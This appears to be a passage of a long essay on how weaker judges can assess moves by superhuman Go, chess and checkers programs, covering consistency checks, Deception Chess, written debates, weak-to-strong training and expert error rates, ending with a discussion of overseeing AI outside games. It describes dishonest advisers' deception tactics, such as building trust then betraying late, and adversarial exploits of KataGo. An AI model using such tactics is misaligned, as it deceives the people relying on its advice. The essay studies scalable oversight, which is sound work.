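Shin concluded that KataGo was setting problems for him, whereas Kasparov had concluded that Deep Blue saw further than he could. Even if Shin was right, extra caution wasn't the obvious response. A move that works only against weak replies loses ground against good ones, so a player who can find the good replies should play them and take the gain. The risk for a human is that the program may have correctly estimated which replies he would miss.

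### When the program expects the wrong opponent

In game two, KataGo entered a long, complicated corner sequence. Morse thinks KataGo overestimated how hard the complications would be for Shin, who had memorised the answers from studying with KataGo. KataGo's training opponents work out every position as they go, so it cannot account for a player who already knows the sequence. Its handicap mode also assumes an opponent that is a version of KataGo with less search, which may make quite different mistakes from a human champion.

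Wang and colleagues' attacker relies even more on its model of the opponent. It used KataGo's network to predict human opponents' moves too, and novices beat it.

Later in game two, Shin survived a fight with KataGo, which Morse says no one had done before. Spectators who gave their copies of KataGo more time found different moves, but Morse hesitates to call the moves it played mistakes. Those moves may have slightly reduced KataGo's chance of winning, although it was behind throughout.

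Shin's margin in game three means that he gave up only about 7 points of his starting advantage, less than a fair komi of about 7.5. Morse mentions but doesn't believe the interpretation that Shin could therefore hold KataGo to a close game without a handicap. KataGo was probably playing less aggressively than it could have, and in an even game Shin would have had no lead to give up in exchange for simpler positions.

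## Experiments on judging a stronger chess player without knowing the best move

A reviewer usually has to judge a stronger player's move in an unsolved position, with no better engine to consult. KataGo's ring-shaped groups were an easier case, because once someone had found them, any amateur could see which move saved the stones. Researchers and hobbyists have tried to judge chess moves under roughly the harder conditions. Some looked for contradictions in an engine's own evaluations, some took advice from stronger players who might be lying, and some used a weaker program to judge the moves.

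### Testing an engine against itself

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for positions whose correct values must be related, even though nobody knows what those values are. Each check has this form:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) is true, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must be true

Here x₁ and x₂ are positions, and f(x) is the engine's evaluation of x. P might be "x₂ is x₁ with the two sides swapped", and Q "the two evaluations are equal". If P holds and Q fails, at least one of the evaluations is wrong. The researchers used four rules:

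- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning.
- **Recommended move:** playing the move that the engine considers best shouldn't change its evaluation much.
- **Mirrored position:** if White gets Black's setup and Black gets White's, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.
- **Rotated or reflected board:** without pawns or castling, the direction of the board doesn't matter.

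They tested Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations per position, enough for superhuman play. They checked the first three rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For the last rule, they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces, one more than the tablebases cover, and compared each with its seven rotations and reflections.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 to +1, like AlphaGo's, so a difference of 0.5 is worth 25 percentage points of expected score.

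| Check | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The differences in the left-hand column are less serious than they may seem. The correct value of a position is always a win, a draw or a loss, so any evaluation in between expresses uncertainty, and a difference of 0.05 is small. The right-hand column counts the serious errors, about 180 among the random positions and 120 among the recommended moves. The rate for rotated boards is also somewhat inflated compared with the others, because the researchers recorded the largest difference among eight versions of each position.

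More search reduced failures, but slowly. Without search, Leela's recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions, compared with 0.2% with 400 simulations and 0.03% with 3,200. Across the thresholds, searching eight times as much cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Sampling positions at random also understates how many serious failures exist. The researchers wrote a program that started with 1,000 random positions, kept those where Leela's evaluations were most inconsistent, and combined and altered them over 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 simulations, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the program found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues similarly found KataGo's blind spot only when an opponent steered games towards it.

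### A contradiction worked through

In one position from a master game, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After that move, its estimate fell to zero.

To compare the two evaluations on Leela's own scale, Fluri and colleagues use this relation:

chance of winning = (evaluation + 1 − chance of a draw) / 2

If we ignore draws, 68% corresponds to +0.36 for Black. Leela always evaluates from the point of view of the player to move. After the rook move that player is White, so a consistent engine would report −0.36. Leela's estimate that Black could no longer win corresponds to +1 for White.

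The contradiction proves that Leela made an error, but not what the error was. Leela might have been too optimistic before the move or too pessimistic after it. It could even have been right that Black stood well, but wrong about which move to play. In this case, a person can verify that the rook move was a blunder, because it gives White an opportunity to checkmate.

Most contradictions don't include a checkmate that shows which evaluation is wrong. If Leela evaluates a position and its mirror image differently, a reviewer learns that it can't be trusted there, but not which evaluation is closer to the truth. Leela may still have chosen a good move, because errors that affect all its options equally cancel out when it compares them, as they do in backgammon.

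### Why passing proves nothing

A program that called every position a draw would pass all four checks, and so would a program with a consistent misconception. For example, KataGo would probably misjudge a ring-shaped group just as badly if someone rotated the board. Wang and colleagues exposed the error by swapping the colours, but they designed that check after learning that rings were the problem, and a check can catch only the kinds of contradiction its designer thought of.

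Nor does a low failure rate show that a program is strong. Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish, which at the time could evaluate positions with either a neural network or older handwritten rules. To play as well as Leela, the network version had to examine 81,000 positions per search and the handwritten version about 4.1 million. In the mirrored-position test, the two compared like this:

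| Stockfish version | Positions examined | Evaluations differ by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81,000 | 4.7% |
| Handwritten rules | 4.1 million | 1.4% |
| Handwritten rules | 81,000 | 4.5% |

The versions in the top two rows are about equally strong, yet one contradicts itself more than three times as often. The versions that examine 81,000 positions have nearly the same failure rate, though the one with the network would win a large majority of games between them. The researchers took this as slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluation. (Stockfish's rates aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win once it is confident enough, which exaggerates the differences.)

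### A proposal for dishonest advisers

Consistency checks need almost no chess skill from the reviewer, but they don't use the reasons a strong player could give for a move. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment to test whether a weak player can use such reasons when the adviser may be hostile.

In one proposed experiment, a player would receive advice from a single, much stronger program, called an oracle, that is either friendly or trained to make the player lose. The player would know the probability of each but not which one is advising. At first, all the participants would be programs, so that they could learn through millions of games. People could take over the player's role later. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice and could then only keep it or switch to a suggested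 move, which would show whether the advice had made a difference.

Miller and colleagues were most interested in the probability of friendliness below which a player does best to ignore all of the oracle's advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because the oracle would have to be more likely to be friendly before its advice was useful.

A player can sometimes benefit from following an adviser who is probably hostile. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors, only the adviser knows which, and there is a 15% chance the adviser is friendly. Obeying wins at least 15% of the time, while guessing wins 10%. Similarly, a chess player in a hopeless position has nothing to lose by obeying. To keep such cases from distorting the results, the researchers suggested tracking how the player rated its own chances, or using a version of Go in which the player maximises points and so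 nearly always has more to lose.

They also saw that honesty would not be enough for the friendly oracle. The best move can look weird to a human, so the oracle may have to look for a strong move that also seems strong. A hostile oracle can say anything the friendly one says in a move's favour. The hostile oracle's own problem is to find moves that look good to this particular player and fail only later.

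The paper contains no results. Three years later, users of LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a major topic, tried something similar with human advisers.

### Two games of Deception Chess

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a player called Alex, rated very roughly 800 to 900, faced a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Alex had three advisers rated up to about 1600. Zane advised him honestly, while the other two, Aphyer and Adam, tried to make him lose. All four discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

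Alex won. But when the game was over, he put 70% on Aphyer being the honest adviser.

Alex's success was only loosely connected to how well he judged the advisers. At move 17 he accepted a pawn advance from Adam that an engine later identified as White's first big mistake. At move 21, all three advisers privately thought the queen's best square was d5. Aphyer wanted to steer Alex away from it, so he invented a worry that the queen would get trapped there. Alex believed him and chose a quieter square. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped and that the quieter move was best. The honest adviser had recommended a serious mistake, which Aphyer prevented by accident while gaining Alex's trust.

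At move 30 Zane recommended pushing a pawn, which he thought led to a simple win. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex played something else. The choice hardly mattered, because the opponent had started giving pawns away. Aphyer had planned to give mostly good advice until late in the game and then betray Alex, but the opponent collapsed too soon. He thought another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough.

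The second game had a different result. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his three advisers, one honest and two dishonest, were rated about 1900. Max made the decisive mistake when he took a rook with a knight, as the dishonest adviser Blake had suggested, and left his queen where White could capture it. The honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder, but time was short. Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying.

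Alex won despite trusting a lying adviser, and Max lost despite correctly distrusting one. Identifying the liar and choosing a good move are evidently different skills, at least under time pressure, but two games are too few to show much more. Max had also misunderstood how many liars there were and sometimes misread chess notation, which an honest adviser could have helped him with. Zane later wrote that he never organised more than two games.

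Alex did find it easier to evaluate suggested moves than to think of good ones. His advisers kept proposing moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered, which is encouraging for supervising stronger players. He doubted that this would hold for a larger gap in skill.

There is also no baseline for how often players wrongly accuse honest advisers. Chris Land, who set up another version of the game in which players judge single moves, remarked that almost any human advice looks deceptive against a reasonably strong opponent. Zane's recommendation at move 21 is an example. To measure how well players detect lies, someone would need to run many games in which every adviser is honest and count the false accusations.

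### Written debates over one move

A full game involves dozens of decisions as well as the opponent's errors. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) isolated a single choice by posting two positions on LessWrong with arguments for competing moves. He wrote both sides' arguments, taking the roles of two imaginary AIs.

In the first position, one side argued for moving Black's queen to c5 and the other for exchanging queens. Five readers gave a preference, and three chose the exchange, the weaker move. Those three included the strongest reader, who was rated 2100 and was a better player than Willis. However, the two moves were close in value and both left Black better off, so the mistake was mild and the position was a poor test.

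The readers' reasons are more informative than the count. One reader first favoured the honest side, then changed his mind because it defended its move with a long line he couldn't check, and the extra detail made the argument look like a trick. Another reader chose correctly, but mainly because the queen move looked like something a computer would find and the exchange looked human. He took strangeness as a sign of quality, as Kasparov had with Deep Blue. This time it worked, partly because the reader was guessing how Willis had picked the position.

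In the second position, one move was much better than the other, and readers could question both sides. White's correct move was to push a pawn one square to h3, which an engine rated at +2 for White. The dishonest side recommended pushing it two squares to h4, which the engine rated at −2. The reader who had distrusted the long line asked several questions and bluffed by telling both sides that he trusted neither and asking them to compare two other moves. He then chose h4 with 75% confidence.

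He tested what would happen if Black moved a knight to e4, but never asked about the reply that mattered, Black capturing a pawn on g4. The dishonest side had falsely explained why White would be fine after that capture. After seeing the engine's analysis, he wrote that even six moves into the line he couldn't see why Black was winning. Willis thought that asking the honest side about its opponent's claims would have revealed the disagreement, although the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe.

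Another reader, rated about 1400, leaned towards the honest side in both positions. He noticed that the dishonest arguments left out some of the opponent's obvious replies. Overall, the readers preferred the better move in three of seven judgements, which is about chance. Seven judgements are far too few to tell whether debate helps, and Willis was not a superhuman adviser on either side.

### Weaker engines as judges

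In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used Hyatt's engine, Crafty, to compare the world chess champions. They scored each champion by how much worse Crafty rated his moves, on average, than its own choices. José Raúl Capablanca scored best. Critics objected that Crafty, with its limited search, was weaker than some of the champions. Guid and Bratko replied in a later study that a stronger program or a deeper search was unlikely to reverse the order of two players whose scores differed significantly.

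A judge that often misjudges single moves can still compare two players by averaging over many moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one champion really loses 0.10 pawns per move and another 0.13, and that the judge's estimate for a single move is typically off by 0.30. One move from each player is too few to tell them apart. But over 2,000 moves by each, the random error in the difference between their averages shrinks to about 0.01 pawns, which is small enough to detect the real difference of 0.03.

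A larger sample doesn't remove an engine's bias, just as it doesn't in backgammon rollouts. An engine that undervalues sacrifices will mark down a player who sacrifices often. Because the engine's preferred moves lose nothing by its own evaluation, no player can score better than the engine. A weaker engine may be able to rank two stronger players correctly, but this method can't show that either player is stronger than the engine.

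### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another way to use a weak judge is to let it train a stronger program and see whether the student becomes better than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with language models, including on chess puzzles. They trained weak models on 50,000 puzzles, had them choose moves for another 50,000, trained stronger models on those answers, and tested the results on 5,000 more. They measured success by this fraction:

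gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

A student trained on the teacher's answers has recovered half of the gap if the teacher solves 30% of the puzzles, the student solves 50%, and the student would have solved 70% after training on correct answers.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), which covers the same kinds of task and may be restating OpenAI's results, reports that weak supervision recovered much of the performance gap on chess puzzles when teacher and student were close in ability, but less as the student got larger. On ordinary language tasks, recovery rose with the student's size. Chess therefore looked like a discouraging case. The strong models' original training had also included chess games, so some of their skill did not come from the teacher.

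Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, improved on those results, now three years old, by discarding most of the teacher's answers. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's move was correct, then kept only the answers it rated most likely to be correct. The table lists some of the students and the percentage of test puzzles each one solved. All students in the same row trained on the same number of puzzles.

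| Teacher and its score | Student | Random teacher answers | Filtered teacher answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-1B | 34.7% | 37.4% | 37.7% |
| OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

In the bottom row, the student did better with a poor teacher's filtered answers than with correct ones, mostly because the filter kept a better set of puzzles to learn from. These puzzles tended to be easier, and about 95% of the teacher's answers to them were correct. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's answers with the official ones, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before, so the official answers were not worse in any important way.

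However, some of the teacher's supposed errors weren't errors by the standard of Stockfish, a much stronger engine. Each puzzle lists only one correct move. When the researchers used Stockfish to check moves that the filter trusted but the answer key rejected, it often rated the teacher's move higher than the listed one.

The improvement is real, but the method still needs ground truth, because the filter learned from puzzles with known answers, drawn from the same collection as the ones it later judged. The filter also worked less well for the larger OLMo2 models, a pattern similar to the one from 2023. The 13B student reached only 76% of the score achieved by training on correct answers, while the smallest student reached 99%. "Strong" here refers to the size of the language model rather than its skill at chess, since every student trained on a weak teacher's answers solved fewer than half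 of the puzzles.

### Finding errors, ranking players and certifying moves

Without a stronger program, a reviewer in March 2016 could have tested AlphaGo's move 37, at P10, by rotating the board and running AlphaGo again. Inconsistent results could have exposed an error in its evaluation, but consistent results would not have shown that the move was sound. A weaker engine might have correctly ranked AlphaGo above Lee by averaging its grades over the hundreds of moves in their five games. Its evaluation of move 37 alone would still have been noisy, and probably biased in the same direction as the commentators' judgments.

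Advisers at least address the particular move, and sometimes they can prove their case. If an adviser claims a forced checkmate, the judge can verify it without trusting the adviser. Kim Myungwan's analysis of the wedge in game four came close to such a proof. For move 37, though, any line an honest adviser gave would have ended in a position the judge also couldn't evaluate, and a dishonest adviser could have offered an equally plausible line for a different move.

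## How far an expert's verdict of mistake can be trusted

When nobody can check a move directly, the weight an expert's objection deserves depends on how often such objections turn out to be right. The famous cases are a poor guide to that rate, since many became famous because the expert was wrong, although one game of checkers became famous because the expert was right.

### Tinsley's warning

Marion Tinsley, the world checkers champion, lost only seven games in the last 45 years of his life. In December 1990 he visited Edmonton for a 14-game match against the program Chinook. Jonathan Schaeffer, the project's leader, moved Chinook's pieces. *Chinook* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996) recounts the program's history.

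In the tenth game, Chinook's tenth move was to move a piece from g1 to h2, according to Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022). As Schaeffer let go of the piece, Tinsley looked up in surprise and said, "You're going to regret that." Schaeffer recalls in *Marion Tinsley* (1996) thinking that his program was searching 20 moves deep and had found an advantage. Several moves later Chinook rated the position equal, then better for Tinsley, then bad for itself, and finally the team resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that he had known by move 11 that he would win. Chinook would have had to look 60 moves ahead to see that its tenth move lost.

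Tinsley was right at once, against a program that searched deeply and rated its own position as better. But Chinook was not superhuman. Tinsley won that match 1–0 with 13 draws and beat Chinook again in 1992 by four wins to two, so he was judging a somewhat weaker opponent. Schaeffer says Tinsley was rarely wrong about such things, but doesn't say how many of his warnings proved false. Futility Closet's *A Jump Ahead* (2014) embellishes the story by moving the remark to the 1992 match and having Tinsley look 64 moves ahead. In one game of the real 1992 match, Tinsley himself made a weak tenth move. The Spectator (1992) reported that Chinook's scores rose with every move after it and that Chinook won.

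### The cases side by side

This table lists Tinsley's warning alongside the main cases from Go, chess and backgammon. A case counts as settled if the best available check gave an answer, even if that check was only another program's estimate.

| Move | Expert verdict | Later verdict | Referee | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook's tenth move, 1990 | Mistake | Losing mistake | Rest of the game, deeper search | By the end of the game |
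| AlphaGo's move 37, game two | Relay error or mistake | Sound, with equally good alternatives | KataGo | Nearly four years |
| AlphaGo's move 79, game four | Mistake, according to Kim | Mistake | Analysis by several professionals | Hours |
| AlphaGo's move 58, game five | Mistake | Mistake by estimate, in a game it won | Fan, using AlphaGo's data | About six months |
| Deep Blue's 44...Rd1, game one | Deep calculation, in the popular story | Bug | Deep Blue's engineers | One night for them, years for the public |
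| Deep Blue's last moves, game two | Winning, so Kasparov resigned | Allowed a draw | Players with engines | Overnight |
| Splitting with an opening 4-1 | Worse than slotting | Very slightly better | Rollouts | About three years |
| Early 3-3 invasion | Beginner's error | Playable | KataGo and professional games | Adopted quickly, never proved |
| AlphaZero's 58...g4 | "Practically definitely a wrong move" | Unknown | None published | Unsettled |
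| KataGo's neglect of its ring-shaped groups | No objection before 2022 | Losing mistakes | Capture of the stones | About three years |
| KataGo's third move against Shin | Aimed at a weaker opponent | Unknown | Program's log, unpublished | Unsettled |

In three of these cases, experts wrongly called the move a mistake (move 37, splitting and the 3-3 invasion). In three they were right, and in three they missed or admired a real error. The even split is an accident of which stories survive, so it doesn't show how often experts are right. How long each case took to settle is more informative. People settled a case within a day when they could play out a concrete line that refuted the move or saved the game. Move 37 had no such line, so it wasn't settled until outsiders had a better program.

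### Why experts object to sound moves

Experts sometimes mistake a good move for an error because they misjudge what the program is aiming for. AlphaGo gave up points when that made a win more likely, and commentators who were counting territory saw blunders. But people can also excuse a real error by claiming that the program had a different aim. When KataGo lost by passing too early, critics argued that it was reasonably treating the game as over, as a person would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the features that help KataGo play under human scoring. KataGo therefore lost under the rules it had trained on.

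An expert can also be wrong about what kind of opponent the program is set up to play, as with KataGo's handicap mode or a chess program that gives odds. A reviewer can rule out both misunderstandings by checking the program's settings, which requires no skill at the game.

Settings don't help when the program has looked further ahead, as KataGo had when Morse called one of its moves a blunder, or when the expert is relying on a rule of thumb. "Don't give away fourth-line territory" and "don't invade at 3-3 in the opening" summarised much experience, but from positions that differed in ways nobody had noticed. An expert who applies such a rule feels equally certain whether or not the position is an exception.

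### Why programs really err

Bugs leave nothing for an expert to find in the position, because no chess reasoning produced the move. Only the engineers could explain 44...Rd1.

Some mistakes are failures of search. Deep Blue's search stopped just short of finding the perpetual check, Chinook's stopped far short of finding its loss, and AlphaGo's neglected Lee's wedge. More search would have helped Deep Blue and Chinook, so running the program again for longer is a sensible way to test an expert's verdict of mistake.

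Checking a move with a longer search is least reliable on positions unlike the program's training data. KataGo misjudged some of its ring-shaped groups even after a billion simulations. Yet PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* reports Pelrine saying that any human would have found his manoeuvre "easy to spot". If a longer search changes the program's choice, the reviewer has reason to suspect the original move. If the choice stays the same, the program may be right, or its network may be wrong about every position the search reaches.

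### The same expert, two programs

Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 moves and objects to 60% of the errors and 5% of the sound moves. The numbers are invented. Here are the results for a program that errs on 2% of its moves and for one that errs on 20%:

| | Program errs on 2% | Program errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 200 |
| Errors the expert flags | 12 | 120 |
| Sound moves the expert flags | 49 | 40 |
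| Share of flagged moves that are errors | 20% | 75% |
| Share of accepted moves that are errors | 0.9% | 9.5% |

In general, if e is the program's error rate, h the share of errors the expert flags and f the share of sound moves the expert flags:

share of flagged moves that are errors = e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

The expert is equally skilled in both columns, but three in four objections are right against the weaker program and only one in five against the stronger one. This is because the stronger program plays far more sound moves for every mistake, so more of the expert's objections are false alarms. To be right half the time against the stronger program, the expert would have to cut false alarms from 5% of sound moves to about 1.2%.

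The share of an expert's objections to a strong program's moves that are right may be even lower than 20%, because the program's remaining errors tend to be harder to see, as they were for the amateurs in Lan and colleagues' tests. If the expert caught 30% of the program's errors instead of 60%, only 11% of the objections would be right.

If a second expert of equal skill independently objects to the same move, the chance that it is an error rises from 20% to 75%. But Go teachers all learned the same rule about the 3-3 invasion, so objections from a hundred of them would have been only slightly stronger evidence than an objection from one.

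The error rate also changes with the position. With a small search, KataGo got about a quarter of the hardest endgame problems wrong, so the right-hand column can apply even to a superhuman program if it handles the position badly. An expert who can explain why a position is unusual for the program therefore has a better case for calling the move a mistake than one who only finds it odd.

Researchers could measure rates like these for human games. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) pairs dan-level reviewers' comments on about 69,000 positions from Go games with KataGo's evaluations. Researchers could use it to count how often a reviewer criticised a move that KataGo rates as fine, and how often a reviewer failed to criticise a bad one. But these reviewers were commenting on players weaker than themselves, and experts reviewing a superhuman program would probably do worse. Using KataGo as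 the standard would also mean counting its errors as correct.

### Why the famous cases mislead

People are more likely to retell the story of a strange move that proves the experts wrong than of one that loses. The expert in the right-hand column, for example, makes 120 correct objections and 40 false ones. If people retell one in ten of the false objections but only one in 60 of the correct ones, the public hears four stories of the expert being wrong and two of the expert being right. A reader would conclude that this expert is usually wrong, although three in four of the objections are correct.

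Missed errors are even harder to count. They are reported only if somebody later finds them, as players did with Kasparov's draw and researchers did with KataGo's rings. An unknown number of accepted moves may also be mistakes.

### What happened when people overruled engines

Records of freestyle chess tournaments avoid this selection because they include every move, even the dull ones. Players in these tournaments could consult any engines but made the final choice themselves. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) compared 129 games from three freestyle finals with 84 games that leading engines of the same period played alone. It estimated ratings from the quality of the moves, as judged by the engine Rybka 3.

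| Players | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Human–engine teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

A lead of 121 points means an expected score of about 67%. Over the first 60 moves, the lead shrinks to 56 points, or an expected score of about 58%, which is harder to distinguish from chance. By 2013, engines alone played about as well as the teams had five years earlier.

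Many teams had used older versions of Rybka, so Rybka 3's evaluations may have been biased towards their moves. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* avoids this problem by evaluating the moves with Stockfish 4, and it covers all eight tournaments in the series. Teams supplied half the performances but took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's. But they took slightly less than half of the top places for average error. Average error is the better measure because the teams steered games into positions with fewer reasonable moves, where it is easier to agree with any engine. The evidence that people improved on their engines is therefore weaker than the reputation of freestyle chess suggests.

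Success in human–engine chess did not depend on being a chess expert either. Two amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, using three computers, beat teams of strong grandmasters to win a 2005 tournament, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2022) found that performance in human–engine chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to the players' own chess ability. By anecdotal accounts, the best teams ran several engines and did not automatically play any engine's first choice. They may have gained more from knowing when to trust which engine than from spotting mistakes themselves.

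In principle a weaker partner can still contribute. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, combined Leela with Maia, a program that imitates human play, and found a high potential for the pair to do better than either one. A human partner would have to recognise when the weaker player's move is the right one, and few people have tested whether humans can. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, classified 84 recent lines of chess research and found only seven that evaluated how well humans and AI complement each other. They also warn against the common mistake of judging a pair only by how much the human improves. If a player rated 2000 reaches 3400 with the help of an engine rated 3500, the player has improved enormously, but the engine would have done better alone.

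In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. The 33rd world championship final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, and ten people shared the title. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of the former champion A.S. Dronov, one of the players. The previous final was almost as even, and a user in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* notes that, apart from the player who finished last, nobody won or lost more than two games.

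Some of these players may have overruled their engines, but no override led to a win or a loss on the board in the 33rd final. Human judgement could still have helped, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and a good override might only avoid a loss that would otherwise have come many moves later. But it is almost impossible to show from these results that human judgement still adds anything.

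### Professional commentary and Shin's corrections

Go players have also checked professional commentary against KataGo, though less systematically. In *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, the amateur Knotwilg (2022) did this with Lee's published comments on his own games. Another user, CDavis7M (2022), objected that Lee's judgement had been right for Lee, because many of KataGo's suggestions gain very little and are too difficult even for professionals to follow up. That objection holds if "mistake" means a practical mistake, but it doesn't show whether KataGo's move is better.

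CDavis7M also gave an example of a professional wrongly criticizing a human's move. The professional, possibly the Japanese master Shusai, called it "Incomprehensible - a 4-dan idea", but KataGo estimated that the move lowered the player's win rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Chinese professionals reportedly used a very similar insult for a move by AlphaGo, so experts can evidently misjudge an unfamiliar idea whether a human or a machine plays it.

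Shin Jinseo's corrections of KataGo, made in commentaries for the Korean channel Baduk TV, are more interesting because he could see the engine's answer. But the evidence for them is a second-hand report, from Morse to Lantz, of a few moves, with no positions and no count of how often Shin was right. Anyone with the positions could make a first check by playing Shin's move, letting KataGo search from there, and seeing whether its estimate for that move rises above the one for its own choice.

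Shin's objections probably deserve more trust when they rest on calculation. Morse thinks Shin read out sequences better than KataGo in all three of their 2026 games, but fell short in choosing between, for example, three different lines that led to wins by about 7, 8 and 9 points. Morse also says that KataGo's developers welcome positions, usually very complicated ones, in which it misreads whether a group lives, and train it on them. So people do find real errors in a superhuman program, and they seem most likely to succeed when they can work out the answer move by move.

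### Signs that helped, and signs that didn't

A concrete refutation was the best way to tell errors from good moves. In the invented example with the strong program, the expert made 12 correct objections and 49 false ones. Suppose the expert can back up half of the correct ones with a line that survives checking, but only one of the false ones. Then 6 of the 7 objections with a refutation are right, compared with 6 of the 54 without one. An objection is therefore much more reliable when the expert can answer "what would you play against it?", though requiring an answer would also mean dismissing Tinsley's warning if he couldn't explain in time what he had seen.

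A sharp drop in a program's evaluation of its position is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but it often comes too late and doesn't identify the move responsible, as in AlphaGo's fourth game. A steady evaluation, as in its fifth game, is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

Disagreement between engines is a good reason to look closer, but like a failed consistency check, it doesn't show which evaluation is wrong. Sadler's engines did not rate AlphaZero's 15.a4 highly, and whether they were right is still unresolved. Agreement is reassuring only if the engines are different enough not to make the same mistakes.

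Observers could tell almost nothing about a move's quality from how strange it looked. Move 37 and 44...Rd1 both looked bizarre, but move 37 was sound and 44...Rd1 was caused by a bug. Strangeness would be a warning sign only if a program's errors looked strange more often than its good moves, and a program that plays better than people will make many good moves that people don't expect.

Confidence was not a reliable sign that a judgment was correct, whether it came from a person or a program. Chinook reported an advantage after its losing move, as KataGo did while its ring-shaped groups were being surrounded. Kasparov was so sure he was lost that he resigned a drawn position. Tinsley was rightly sure that Chinook had made a mistake, but the teachers who called the 3-3 invasion a beginner's error were sure too.

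## Whether the lesson holds for AI work outside games

Hassabis wrote in 2026 that move 37 was a sign that the techniques behind AlphaGo were ready for real scientific problems. Others saw the same match as a warning that people may not be able to supervise a system that is better than they are at the work.

People disagree about whether human reviewers would catch an AI system pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. Some expect such a system to produce conspicuously bad results, which reviewers would reject. Others argue that reviewers can't count on bad results standing out, because a very capable system's best results may look as strange as its worst. If Go professionals had trouble telling AlphaGo's good strange moves from its bad ones, doctors and engineers might have the same trouble with a strange treatment or design.

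### The efficiency argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the second view while the match was still going on. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he pointed out that people expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory. AlphaGo didn't need one, and positions that professionals thought were even may have been nearly lost for Lee.

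He also argued that an observer who prefers a different move from the one AlphaGo plays should conclude that the preferred move was worse than it looked or that AlphaGo's was better. He compared people who think they can spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices just by looking.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a site about AI alignment, gives the general idea. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict in advance. It may misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but the observer can't know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. For choices, the condition is:

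expected value of the agent's choice ≥ expected value of any alternative the observer can think of

Efficiency is judged by the agent's own goals. AlphaGo's goal was to win, and its commentators judged its moves by the same goal, so a move that served AlphaGo's goal well was also good by their standards. Outside games, a reviewer may be trying to find out whether the system has the right goal. Efficiency gives the reviewer a reason not to blame an odd result on incompetence, but the result could still come from a goal that nobody wanted.

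### The argument after game four

Lee won game four the day after Yudkowsky posted his comments. Yudkowsky added a note that AlphaGo's loss had at least partly invalidated them, and called the program "superhuman with bugs". He now thought that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow, but that a few were real mistakes.

Irpan (2016) had reasoned in much the same way about a slack move late in game two, which he called consolidation, and he was probably right about that move. But he also considered a 5–0 result possible, partly because he thought game programs had an exact measure of their own uncertainty. Game four showed that this measure could be far from exact.

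AlphaGo's blunder in that game is only moderate evidence against efficiency, since nobody had predicted it. KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups are much stronger evidence, because once researchers had found the weakness, an amateur could predict what kind of position KataGo would misjudge and in which direction. By Arbital's definition, KataGo was not efficient even relative to amateurs.

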